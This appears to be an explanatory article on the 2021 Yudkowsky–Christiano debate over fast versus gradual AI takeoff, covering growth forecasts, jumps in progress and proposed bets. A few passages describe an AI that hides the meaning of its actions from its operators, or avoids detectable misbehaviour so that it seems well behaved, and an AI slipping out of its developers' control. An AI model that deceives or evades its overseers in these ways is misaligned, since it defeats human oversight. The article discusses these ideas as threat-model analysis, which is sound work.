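# Eliezer-world and Paul-world: two pictures of AI takeoff and the attempts to tell them apart

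## What are Eliezer-world and Paul-world?

Eliezer-world and Paul-world are two pictures of how AI takeoff might happen. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having capabilities far beyond those of humans. The pictures are named after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who research AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. In Eliezer-world, life and economic growth stay roughly normal until AI capabilities suddenly jump. In Paul-world, AI improves gradually, attracts enormous investment and visibly transforms the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

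Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in a Discord chat room in the autumn of 2021, and Ajeya Cotra joined them for much of it. The *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* series collects the chats. It lists Yudkowsky's affiliation as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Christiano's as the Alignment Research Center, and Cotra's as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk.

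*Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay on Christiano's blog, prompted the discussion. On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky spent the afternoon and evening pasting passages from it into the chat and answering them one at a time. Christiano joined at about 10:15 that night, and the two argued until after midnight. They resumed on 20 September, and Cotra joined them the next day. According to MIRI's index of the conversations, all three talked again from 22 to 24 September, and Yudkowsky and Christiano had a last exchange on and off from 19 October to 27 November. MIRI put the transcripts online almost unedited. It published the discussion of the essay on 22 November 2021 and the final transcripts of the series on 28 February 2022, the day before its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced them.

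Yudkowsky had a similar debate with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years.

In the chats, the two pictures were called "Paulverse" and "Eliezerverse". "Paul-world" and "Eliezer-world" are variants of these names. Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, wrote of "Paul's world". Yudkowsky also called the forecasts behind the two pictures "Paul's Prophecy" and "Eliezer's Prophecy". The older labels are "slow" or "soft" takeoff for Christiano's picture and "fast" or "hard" takeoff for Yudkowsky's. A gradualist is someone who expects capabilities and their economic effects to grow without large breaks from trend.

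### The doubling test

Christiano made a forecast that can later be checked against gross world product, the world's total yearly economic output. He predicted that output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and that it will double over an eight-year period before it first doubles within two years. He would call it a hard takeoff if output doubled within one year without a complete four-year doubling first.

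The test is easier to picture as growth rates. If output doubles in T years at a constant yearly rate g, then (1 + g)^T = 2, so g = 2^(1/T) − 1. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Eight-year and two-year doublings mean about 9% and 41%. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. So Christiano was predicting that even the slower phase would bring several years of growth at six or more times the normal rate.

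A smooth path can pass this test and still end in an explosion. Suppose successive doublings of output take eight years, then four, two and one. The four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, so this is a slow takeoff. Yet output has grown sixteenfold in fifteen years, and if the pattern continued it would become infinite one year later, though some physical limit would stop this first. Suppose instead that growth runs at 3% a year, rises to 20% for two years, and then output doubles in the next year. Output grew by only about 53% in the four years before that doubling, so this is a hard takeoff, even though it followed two years of growth unlike anything in modern history.

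Christiano said that he had set the threshold roughly where it would break any plausible historical precedent, which was slightly too strong a claim. AI Impacts, a research group, had found two exceptions around the agricultural revolution in one dataset of estimated past output. In both, output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. When a commenter raised this, Christiano conceded the point, though he doubted the underlying numbers. Estimates of world output before 4,000 BC are mostly estimates of population, so these exceptions matter little.

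Yudkowsky mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". The 5% was his recollection of the current rate, which Christiano put at 3–4%. He accepted the doubling test if an AI that consumes the solar system over a few days counts as the first one-year doubling. He was then happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it, which he called "massively overdetermined". But he never thought output was the natural thing to measure. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from changing it much, and he expected the AI that mattered to bypass the human economy altogether.

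### How the two worlds differ

| | Eliezer-world | Paul-world |
|---|---|---|
| World output | A few per cent a year until the jump | Growth climbs past 19% a year before output doubles in one |
| Source of progress | A new idea, or a threshold that a system suddenly crosses | Scaling of known methods and many modest improvements |
| Investment | Might stay below the cost of a chip factory | Trillions of dollars |
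| Leading developers | One project, possibly off to the side of the main industry | Several large firms and governments |
| Warning | Little that most people would recognise | Years of visible upheaval |

According to MIRI's summary, Christiano argued that we essentially have the technology for AGI already, in systems like OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and need only scale it up over the coming decades. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as widely capable as a human being. Scaling means using more computing power, data and parameters.) This is a bit stronger than what he said. He did think that "stack more layers", the chats' phrase for scaling, would probably suffice with some changes to the training objective. But in a later comment he also thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years. He expected that a replacement technology would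 start out worse than the existing one and that people would see it catching up. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that GPT-3 lacked something important, a "core of generality" that more layers alone would not supply.

Christiano expected far more investment in AI than Yudkowsky did. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending on the order of $100 billion a year on hardware research and $10 billion on AI research, and he expected something more like trillions before transformative AI arrived. His rough estimate for the total cost of building it, including the chips and data centres, was $10 trillion. He thought that making and developing hardware and software might be 10–20% of the economy by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised, though not "super surprised", if more was invested in AGI than in a single factory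 of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

If an industry has already put trillions into a technology, as in Christiano's picture, it is also hard for one team to get far ahead of everybody else. Alexander argues that in a gradual takeoff, the outcome depends on the usual competition between governments and companies, with nobody in overall control, whereas in a sudden one, whoever has the first such AI controls the process. The claim about sudden takeoff holds only if the developer can control the AI, and Yudkowsky expected that the developer could not.

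Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer than they sounded on how long the step from subhuman to superhuman AI would take. Yudkowsky had said that it could take two hours in the middle of a "foom", the chats' word for runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. But he had also said that it could take a couple of years if it was more like the scaling of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A couple of years, Cotra pointed out, "is basically what Paul believes". Christiano ruled out two hours because he thought an AI that could foom in two years would come first, years before one that could foom in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that they would come in that order but disagreed about how much time would separate them. So a large part of the dispute is about the systems that come before the decisive one, and how much they will have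 changed the world by then.

### What "slow" means

"Slow" is a poor word for Christiano's picture. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts reports it, defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. Much of Paul-world would count as moderate on this scale. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model of gradual takeoff Alexander discusses in his later post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also thinks the word is a misnomer. He forecasts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and that significantly superhuman AI will follow within another year.

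Christiano argued in his essay that "slow" takeoff means *faster* progress, because AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. So "slow" does not mean late. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 on either view, the 2030s are already full of powerful AI in Paul-world but look fairly ordinary in Eliezer-world.

Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He objected that the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable is not fixed, because it depends on how you think intelligence scales. He added that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from the present. On the graph he considered correct, the slow curve begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reaches its own peak afterwards. Christiano counts back from the date of superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky counts forward from 2021. Yudkowsky seems right that the essay's wording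 invites confusion about dates, but the objection does not affect the doubling test, which concerns only the order of events.

A slow takeoff can still be dangerous. Christiano wrote that he was predicting relatively continuous and predictable growth in performance, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually". He thought the danger of building AI with the wrong goals was almost independent of takeoff speed. Raemon found Paul's world potentially more frightening, because the strategic situation keeps changing while people try to plan, and fairly dumb systems might kill everyone before smarter ones arrive.

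### How confident was Christiano?

Christiano was less confident in Paul-world than his role in the debate suggests. In the comments under one of the transcripts, he put about 30% on a hard takeoff as the doubling test defines it, and 10–20% on the "crazier world" that Yudkowsky imagines. The difference covers takeoffs that count as hard under the test but are milder than Yudkowsky's, such as the path above with two years of 20% growth, so the outcome could be neither Paul-world nor Eliezer-world. Christiano also gave odds similar to his 10–20% to other strange outcomes, such as no singularity at all or a single dominant power that halts economic growth before any four-year doubling.

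Outside opinion was close to his. Alexander reports that a question built on Christiano's formula on the forecasting site Metaculus stood at 69% in favour of the gradual outcome, down about four points since the debate. Readers of the transcripts, at least, seem to have moved towards Yudkowsky, as the median in an informal survey rose from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Paul) to 9 (strongly Eliezer).

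### Why the difference matters for safety

If weaker systems come years ahead of overwhelming ones and people use them widely, researchers can study how those systems fail and try out remedies while mistakes are still survivable, and governments have time to notice. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff you expect, the less you should worry about getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more you should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. In a sudden takeoff, the common view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. The alignment methods available then have to work the first time, without trial and error on systems of similar power. Christiano agreed that the possibility of a fast takeoff is a big reason to prepare early.

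The weaker systems have this value only if they fail in ways that resemble the later failures and people act on what they see. Yudkowsky doubted that people would act even if the warnings came. He pointed to Covid, when rich countries did not scramble to build more factories once they had most of their own vaccines. He expected much the same inside AI companies. He thought that at some point an AI that partly understands its situation will start to avoid actions its operators would detect as bad, and that the operators will most likely be pleased with how well it behaves.

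## Why would AI progress be smooth, and why would it jump?

### Precursors

The case for a gradual takeoff starts from the claim that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Christiano argued in his essay that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, and would affect growth and military power nearly as much as the smarter one.

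Yudkowsky accepted that there would be predecessors but not that they would matter much. In his first chat with Christiano, he argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but of little use as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes didn't fly 80% slower. No one launched a cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin.

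He also thought that a small gain in ability can completely change an AI's behaviour by changing what it has reason to do. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because it doesn't want to get caught, but one that can hide all of it is free to act.

Christiano answered that he had no strong view about who has 90% of the technology. He claimed instead that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive prototype, only more slowly or less well. This answers the Bitcoin example, but the Wright Flyer is harder to answer, since earlier machines did not fly at all.

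When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed the Flyer again later that month, Cotra pointed out that the first flight barely changed travel, and that it took many years of investment for flight to have a large effect on the industry. On her account, Christiano expects smooth progress only in measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was trying to improve the height flown, so a jump there is no surprise. This is a good answer if the first dangerous AI is as weak as the first aeroplane, but the decades it took for flight to change travel matter little if the AI is already dangerous when it first works.

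AlphaGo is a better test, because people had been measuring the strength of Go programs for decades. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky reviewed these measurements. Programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, per year since 1980. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, four years earlier, and extra computing power explained about one of those stones. So the version that first beat a professional was roughly on trend.

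AlphaGo's successor broke from the earlier trend. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 system (Elo is the usual rating scale for such games). Progress had previously averaged about 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in about five. Christiano first called this five years ahead of schedule, but settled on about ten after allowing for hardware and inflated ratings. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen the "stone" as a measure in hindsight to make the history look neat, but Christiano's graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. On these figures, both men are partly right, because AlphaGo's famous victory was predictable but the progress that followed was a real break. Christiano attributed the break to how little anyone had previously spent on Go.

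### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump is the human species. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, yet humans build nuclear plants and chimpanzees can't build even part of one.

Christiano's explanation is that evolution selected animals for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and a trait that isn't being selected for can change abruptly when it happens to start mattering. Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has no sales department. When the company sets one up, sales leap from nearly nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution did not select for.

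Christiano added that this explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose intelligence improves smoothly with design effort, but evolution still had a one in three chance of producing a sudden leap because it was selecting for other things. The leap can then favour the jumpy view by at most three to one, since its probability under that view can't exceed 100%. Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away the few awkward facts we have usually deserve low prior probabilities, and that a low prior here would allow a much larger update.

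His own reading was that a brain selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough for metallurgy and nuclear physics. Because natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them, he inferred that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must improve performance across many domains at once. This is the "core of generality" that he thought GPT-3 lacked.

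Cotra asked how much of this depended on a new algorithm rather than more brain. Christiano guessed that the difference between humans and chimpanzees was mostly brain size or neuron count, plus similar changes already long under way in primates. He noted that brains grew at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, and that chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever, so whatever makes humans special probably began well before humans. Yudkowsky replied that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and that if adding neurons were enough, large dinosaurs should have done it long ago, because extra brain tissue would have been a relatively smaller burden for them. Christiano and Cotra thought elephants had far fewer synapses than humans, and Christiano added that large animals use much of their brains to run their bodies.

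Cotra then pointed out that the dinosaur argument shows algorithmic progress between dinosaurs and humans, but not a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require such an innovation in the same way. He thought that 95% of the relevant machinery should already have been present in their last common ancestor.

This concession weakens the example as evidence for a single missing idea. It is less of a problem for the claim that a design can cross a threshold after which more of the same brings much larger gains, and such a threshold would be enough for a jump. Christiano's account explains why evolution might have skipped the useful intermediate stages but doesn't show that AI developers will find any. Yudkowsky was right that expecting them to is an assumption about a particular curve, though gradient descent (the trial-and-error adjustment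 by which AI models learn) has at least produced systems that are both shallow and broad, unlike any animal.

### Crowded fields

Christiano expects smaller jumps in fields where more people are working. A lone hobbyist's Go program leaves plenty for a well-funded laboratory to improve. In an industry that has already spent billions, thousands of people have tried the easy improvements, and progress comes from many modest gains. He described the disagreement as "innovation" against "industry", and he argued that innovations start small and come to look like industries as they grow large enough to matter. Even the atomic bomb, his most extreme case, took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

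Carl Shulman, a researcher who joined the discussion, turned this into an argument about probability. He agreed that AI could speed up AI research until progress became explosive. But he argued that it would take a "separate, additional miracle" for AGI to also arrive through an unprecedented algorithmic leap, without worse predecessors, just as the explosion began. He thought the history of technology, especially computer science, suggests that such leaps are very rare.

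Shulman's argument is weaker if the leap starts the explosion, as Yudkowsky believes, because it is then no coincidence that they happen together. Only the claim that such a leap is improbable in itself remains, and that depends on how often such leaps happen.

AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs, and looked for events that jumped ahead of them. For each candidate, it extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the event represented. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, each equal to more than a century of earlier progress. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was not one of them.

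AI Impacts warned against using its count of ten events in 38 trends as a base rate, because it had looked for trends likely to contain breaks. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, separately estimated a base rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the right starting figure for AI was much lower, perhaps 5% before allowing for the chance that this whole way of reasoning is wrong. The results also depend on how one draws the earlier trend, since some measures grow by a fixed amount each year and others by a fixed percentage.

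The kinds of break are more informative than the number of breaks. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War threw shells over 40 kilometres into the air, about six times higher than anything people had launched before, but engineers could reach that height without making a good weapon. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic broke the trend in crossing times for a different reason. Aeroplanes were already much faster than ships, but none had had the range to make the crossing, so the whole speed advantage appeared at once. A general-purpose AI could cause a similar jump if it gained its last missing ability after its other abilities had become far better than ours.

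Yudkowsky thought that bridges and ships were irrelevant to whether AI progress would jump. He imagined someone at the dawn of the hominids measuring how high various species fly, to work out how surprising it would be for one of them to leave the atmosphere. Rob Bensinger of MIRI put the objection more carefully. He argued that whether there is an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning is a fact about computation, and that if one universe had such an algorithm and another didn't, there would be no reason for their bridges to differ. In a follow-up discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he added that someone estimating the effect of the first explosive able to destroy a city should study the physics and spend little time on steam engines.

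Cotra replied that the survey measures how often somebody finds a trick that beats everyone else's efforts when many people are trying hard to improve something, which doesn't assume minds are like bridges. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, thought the record also shows how easily new ideas change the world and how competitive innovation is. Shah pointed out that entirely new physics gave physicists a specific reason to expect nuclear weapons to break from past trends, and he saw nothing comparable in AI.

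This seems a fair but limited use of the survey, which can supply a starting probability. A good argument about how intelligence works should override that probability, but Christiano and Shulman did not think Yudkowsky had one.

Yudkowsky's better objection is that AI may be a crowded field in which few people are working on the approach that leads to AGI. Following the investor Peter Thiel, he called knowledge that is available but not widely shared a "secret", and argued that there are no secrets about the path to AGI in Christiano's picture. A trillion dollars might go into AI while the decisive prototype is "off to one side of that". Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with Google's chips was trying to build anything like it. Christiano replied that AGI technology should at least include AI that automates AI research, which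 is so obviously valuable that companies will not leave it to a small team. The argument from crowded fields holds only to the extent that he is right about this.

### Self-improvement

Christiano wrote that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, where a small change in the neutron multiplication factor can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. This factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the present one. A pile that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001.

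The same arithmetic also gives some support to Christiano. Suppose each unit of progress in AI allows AI systems to find k further units. While k is below the threshold of 1, one unit of human progress leads to 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) units in total. That is 2 units when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If k rises slowly to 1, AI will multiply the output of human researchers many times over before it can sustain progress alone. The Chicago physicists watched their neutron count rise in this way and used it to predict when the pile would go critical. There is no such warning if one new design takes k from 0.3 to 1.2. The existence of a threshold therefore doesn't settle whether progress will jump, because that also depends on how quickly k rises past it.

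Christiano's forecast starts with human researchers making AI about twice as efficient each year. He expected AI to take over most of this work at around the point when it could do it about as fast as they could. The doubling time would then fall to perhaps six months, and progress would speed up from there. If the next three doublings took three months, six weeks and three weeks, the four doublings together would make AI sixteen times as efficient in a little over eleven months, compared with four years for human researchers. If the doubling time kept halving forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within a year of AI taking over the work.

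So Christiano's picture also ends in an explosion, but he rejected a sudden start. He asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it can double its abilities in ten seconds, and not earlier, when doubling takes a year. Cotra summarised the disagreement as being about how long a given AI would need to improve itself to overwhelming power without help. For current systems the answer might be "never". Yudkowsky expects it to fall from "never" to quite a short time, whereas Christiano expects it to fall to a long time and then keep shrinking, perhaps by half each year.

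A commenter on the debate suggested a simple model of a process that is continuous and nevertheless changes character:

dA/dt = h + rA

Here A is the quality of AI, h is the progress that humans make each year, and r is the rate at which AI improves itself. Starting from A = 0, the solution is A = (h/r)(e^(rt) − 1). While A is small, the human term dominates and progress is nearly a straight line. Once A passes h/r, AI contributes more than people do and growth becomes exponential. With h = 1 and r = 0.1, this happens after about seven years:

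| Years | A from human effort alone | A with self-improvement | AI's share of current progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 7 | 7 | 10.1 | 50% |
| 20 | 20 | 63.9 | 86% |
| 30 | 30 | 190.9 | 95% |

Anyone who extrapolated from the first few years would be badly wrong by year 30, even though progress never jumped. But when AI overtakes people as the main source of progress, the total pace is only twice what people could manage alone. Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model and said that his claim about the point where AI overtakes people holds in it. The model ends in exponential growth, though, and he expected growth to become faster than that. To get Yudkowsky's version, r would have to be close to zero for most systems and then jump.

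Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could draw such a graph for real AI. "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" he asked. Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires. For image recognition, that amount had been halving in a bit over a year. This can be measured, but Yudkowsky did not think it was obviously relevant to anything important.

Christiano did think a hard takeoff very likely in one scenario, in which people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and then one day began to. The unused ability would have built up in the meantime.

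### Output, prediction error and abilities

Even if AI improves steadily, the world economy may not show it. Yudkowsky's example was a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations, which he called "economically almost worthless". Such cars could be very valuable in new cities built around them, but governments would not allow those cities to be built. AI could cut the time to design a vaccine from a day to an hour with little effect, because most of the delay is in getting permission to sell it. He expected output to stay on trend because of obstacles like these.

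Christiano found it odd that Yudkowsky kept returning to houses and healthcare. He expected explosive growth to begin with factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and power lines, and doubted that every country would forbid all of these. Cotra added that much of the early gain could come from research, manufacturing and logistics, where regulators interfere less and there are no customers to persuade. Google was already using machine learning to allocate work among its chips.

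This changed Yudkowsky's mind a little. He said that if much better AI were used through whole cycles of chip manufacturing, that would be a more substantial part of a takeoff than he usually imagined. But total economic output might not rise dramatically. If making computing hardware is 2.5% of the economy and it quadruples, total output rises by only 7.5%.

Slow-growing sectors also hold down total growth. Housing and healthcare make up about a third of the American economy. If they keep that share of spending but do not grow, the rest of the economy has to grow by about 28% a year for the total to grow by 19%, the rate that the doubling test requires. Christiano's forecast is therefore more demanding than it sounds, and the economy could fail his test while AI was transforming a large part of it.

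*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, discusses a source of delay besides regulation. Narayanan suggests that the outside world limits how fast AI itself can develop, because products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions for developers to learn from the failures. This takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. The delay slows capabilities as well as their use, so it makes a sudden jump less likely, unless an AI can learn what it needs in the laboratory.

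Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raised a different problem with smooth graphs. As language models grow, their error in predicting text falls along a regular curve, but you can't tell from the curve which abilities will appear when. Nobody could have known in advance, from an error figure, that a model at that level would be useful while a slightly worse one would be a toy. Yudkowsky took this up and asked Christiano which abilities he expected from scaling over the next five years.

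Christiano asked for specific tasks and was willing to forecast any benchmark or industry, but he thought that words like "causality" would end up describing ordinary quantitative improvement, at whatever level the speaker chose. The sudden spikes that Gwern described seemed to him mostly artefacts of measurement. A score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a model has to get ten steps right to solve a sum. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves the whole sum about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

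This artefact can still matter in practice, because an employer who needs the whole sum to be right will also see a program go from useless to useful in a short time. Christiano's forecast can hold if many such tasks cross their thresholds at different times, since their total value can then rise smoothly. He also expected gradual progress in the work that matters most for takeoff. Programmers would get "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would speed up their work considerably before anything could replace them.

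## Which observations were meant to tell the two worlds apart, and who won the bet?

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent part of their chats looking for observations that would be more likely in one world than in the other. They came up with about a dozen, but the only forecast they bet on came from a later exchange in the comments and was about a mathematics contest for teenagers.

### Why it was hard to bet

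Christiano offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. He was frustrated by Yudkowsky's repeated claim that reality surprises people who think like Christiano, and he thought anyone who calls a way of reasoning useless in practice should be able to name a forecast it gets wrong. Yudkowsky answered that a bet needs an actual disagreement. Each man thought his own picture fitted the present world well, so both would forecast the next few years by extending the existing trend. In the chat that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky imagined one such negotiation. He would point out that AI takes less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would happily bet that this trend would continue, and Yudkowsky would protest that it was *his* trend, leaving them with no bet.

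Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but worried about what would count as a break. He also expected measurable trends to hold because developers aim at the benchmarks, which would keep scores on trend even as they stopped reflecting real ability. He thought people would be harder to fool if they relied on their own sense of how intelligent a system seems, but that this would also be much harder to bet on.

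They also cared about different quantities. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would start at under $10 million a year in revenue and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky said he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that". But neither would have been very surprised if Codex had failed to earn money. Christiano would be surprised by a product worth far more than the research behind it, but Yudkowsky wouldn't promise one, because he expected regulation and slow adoption.

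Timing was the worst problem for a bet. Eliezer-world looks ordinary until shortly before the end, so Yudkowsky would have little chance to collect on its most distinctive predictions. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that the two had also looked for events Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but had found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time.

In the comments there, Christiano offered a bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that there would be four consecutive years of more than 10% real growth before 2045, clearly caused by automation. (Four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%, so this condition is easier to meet than a doubling in four years.) Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano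 admitted that this was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

He had earlier suggested collecting several small disagreements. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising events a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. A bit of evidence is the amount that doubles the odds of one view against another. Each event that doesn't happen favors Christiano by log₂(0.95/0.80), or about 0.25 bits, so he gains about 1.2 bits if none of the five happens. Each event that happens favors Yudkowsky by log₂(0.20/0.05), or 2 bits. This seems the right way to compare a view on which strange things happen often with one on which they happen rarely, but Yudkowsky and Christiano never made such a list.

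### The proposed signs

Yudkowsky proposed working backwards from how the two scenarios end and asking which world a given experience would feel more like living in. He named some signs of Paul-world and asked Christiano to do the same for Eliezer-world.

| Sign | Evidence for | Proposed by | How strong they thought it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50 billion invested in one model | Paul-world | Yudkowsky | Weak, since a company could simply decide to do it years before the end |
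| $10 trillion spent on training one model | Paul-world | Yudkowsky | Much stronger |
| Ordinary, fairly good programmers earn $20 million a year | Paul-world | Yudkowsky | Strong, though his view of AI does not rule it out |
| World output doubles over four years before the end | Paul-world | Yudkowsky, from Christiano's forecast | Strong |
| World output grows 10% in a year, clearly because of AI | Paul-world | Christiano | Yudkowsky agreed it would sound much more like Paul-world |
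| AI could run a factory that builds factories, but firms don't use it or it has very mild economic effects | Eliezer-world | Christiano | The "clearest indicator" |
| AI can fully replace programmers, but total investment in improving it is still small | Eliezer-world | Christiano | Strong |
| A DeepMind demo creates far more value than the lab's research cost, perhaps ten times as much | Eliezer-world | Christiano | Strong, if no rival could have done the same |
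| Scaling gets stuck, then a clever idea makes something dramatic happen | Eliezer-world | Christiano | Generally evidence for Yudkowsky |
| One clever idea does more good than four times the computing power | Eliezer-world | Christiano | Very surprising to him within a few years |
| Teams of 10–20 people get 100-fold speed-ups over the previous best as transformative AI approaches | Eliezer-world | Christiano | "So far from paulverse" |
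| A machine proves the Riemann hypothesis before AI greatly speeds up growth | Eliezer-world | Yudkowsky | Christiano did not find it very surprising |

Christiano himself didn't expect some of Yudkowsky's signs of Paul-world. He doubted that there would ever be many programmers earning over $10 million, and he thought that nobody would spend $10 trillion training a single model until people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. He would rather have bet on training runs costing $1 billion, which he thought much more likely than Yudkowsky did. So the signs would be good evidence for Paul-world if they appeared, but their absence would be only weak evidence against it. Yudkowsky also noted that none of the signs had a deadline, so only Paul-world could win on them.

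Christiano's factory and programmer signs are better because each combines an AI ability with the absence of its expected consequence. But they are hard to judge, because if companies still employ programmers, a gradualist can always say that AI can't really replace them yet.

### Transformers and fourfold gains

Yudkowsky was most hopeful about the fourfold gain. He asked whether transformers, the network design that GPT-3 uses, would have met that standard when they were new. Christiano had earlier dismissed transformers because he thought their effect was too small. He then checked the translation figures in the original paper and found that transformers had cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 100 for English to German and about 10 for English to French. He conceded that these gains were "evidence against paulverse", and that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting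 the shapes of proteins, also counted against his view. He added that there are many data points and that some were bound to go against him.

Christiano again pointed to crowding in his defence. AlexNet had been a bigger leap than transformers, and he expected later leaps to be smaller still. He guessed that the most a small team could now improve machine translation was less than tenfold and falling, and that it would be less than twofold for the most important tasks by the time AI could transform the world. If DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by a factor of ten at translation in the following year, he would count it as "a significant strike against Paul". Yudkowsky expected more gains as big as transformers. He thought AGI needed at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four.

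This is a real disagreement about the near future, but it is hard to measure. A new method might reach the old result with a tenth of the computing power, or it might reach a result that the old method couldn't match even with ten times the computing power. Christiano thought the first was much harder to achieve and so would surprise him more. Yudkowsky doubted that any company would release the data needed to check either one for its expensive models.

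Christiano's solution was to estimate how much performance improves when a model becomes ten times larger, and to compare a rival's lead with that improvement. If a tenfold increase normally adds 10 points to a translation score, then an idea that adds 6 points is equivalent to making the model about four times larger (10^0.6). But the sign also counts only if the field is crowded, and he and Yudkowsky had no agreed way of deciding when it was.

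They couldn't agree on how to count past ideas either. Yudkowsky saw one big insight in the discovery of how to train deep networks without their internal signals exploding or dying out. Christiano saw many small insights, which different groups had mostly developed separately.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky picked the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because proving it wouldn't make a huge amount of money. A machine proof therefore wouldn't be part of the economic build-up that Christiano predicted, whereas in Eliezer-world such feats can easily come before the economy changes much. Yudkowsky didn't insist on this example because he suspected that existing techniques, though far from AGI, might be able to prove the hypothesis.

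Christiano gave a probability of 1/3 that a machine would prove it before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say over 90%. Yudkowsky replied that he was mostly confident that such fast growth would not come before the end of the world. He was much less confident that the proof would, and wasn't sure he was even above 50%. He then said maybe 65% if AGI was relatively far off and 40% if it was about five years away, because faster progress would make it less likely that anyone got around to this problem. He also worried that growth might reach 7% without much help from AI.

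So they gave probabilities for different events. If we treat them as the same event anyway, a proof is only weak evidence about takeoff. It favors Yudkowsky by log₂(0.65/0.33), or just under 1 bit, on the longer timeline and by about a quarter of a bit on the shorter one. Christiano weakened that evidence further by saying that a proof was "not that surprising". He didn't know where formal mathematics stood among the useful things AI might do, but guessed somewhere in the middle or lower. He also thought 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first.

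### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. A gold medal usually takes five complete solutions, but in some years four are enough.

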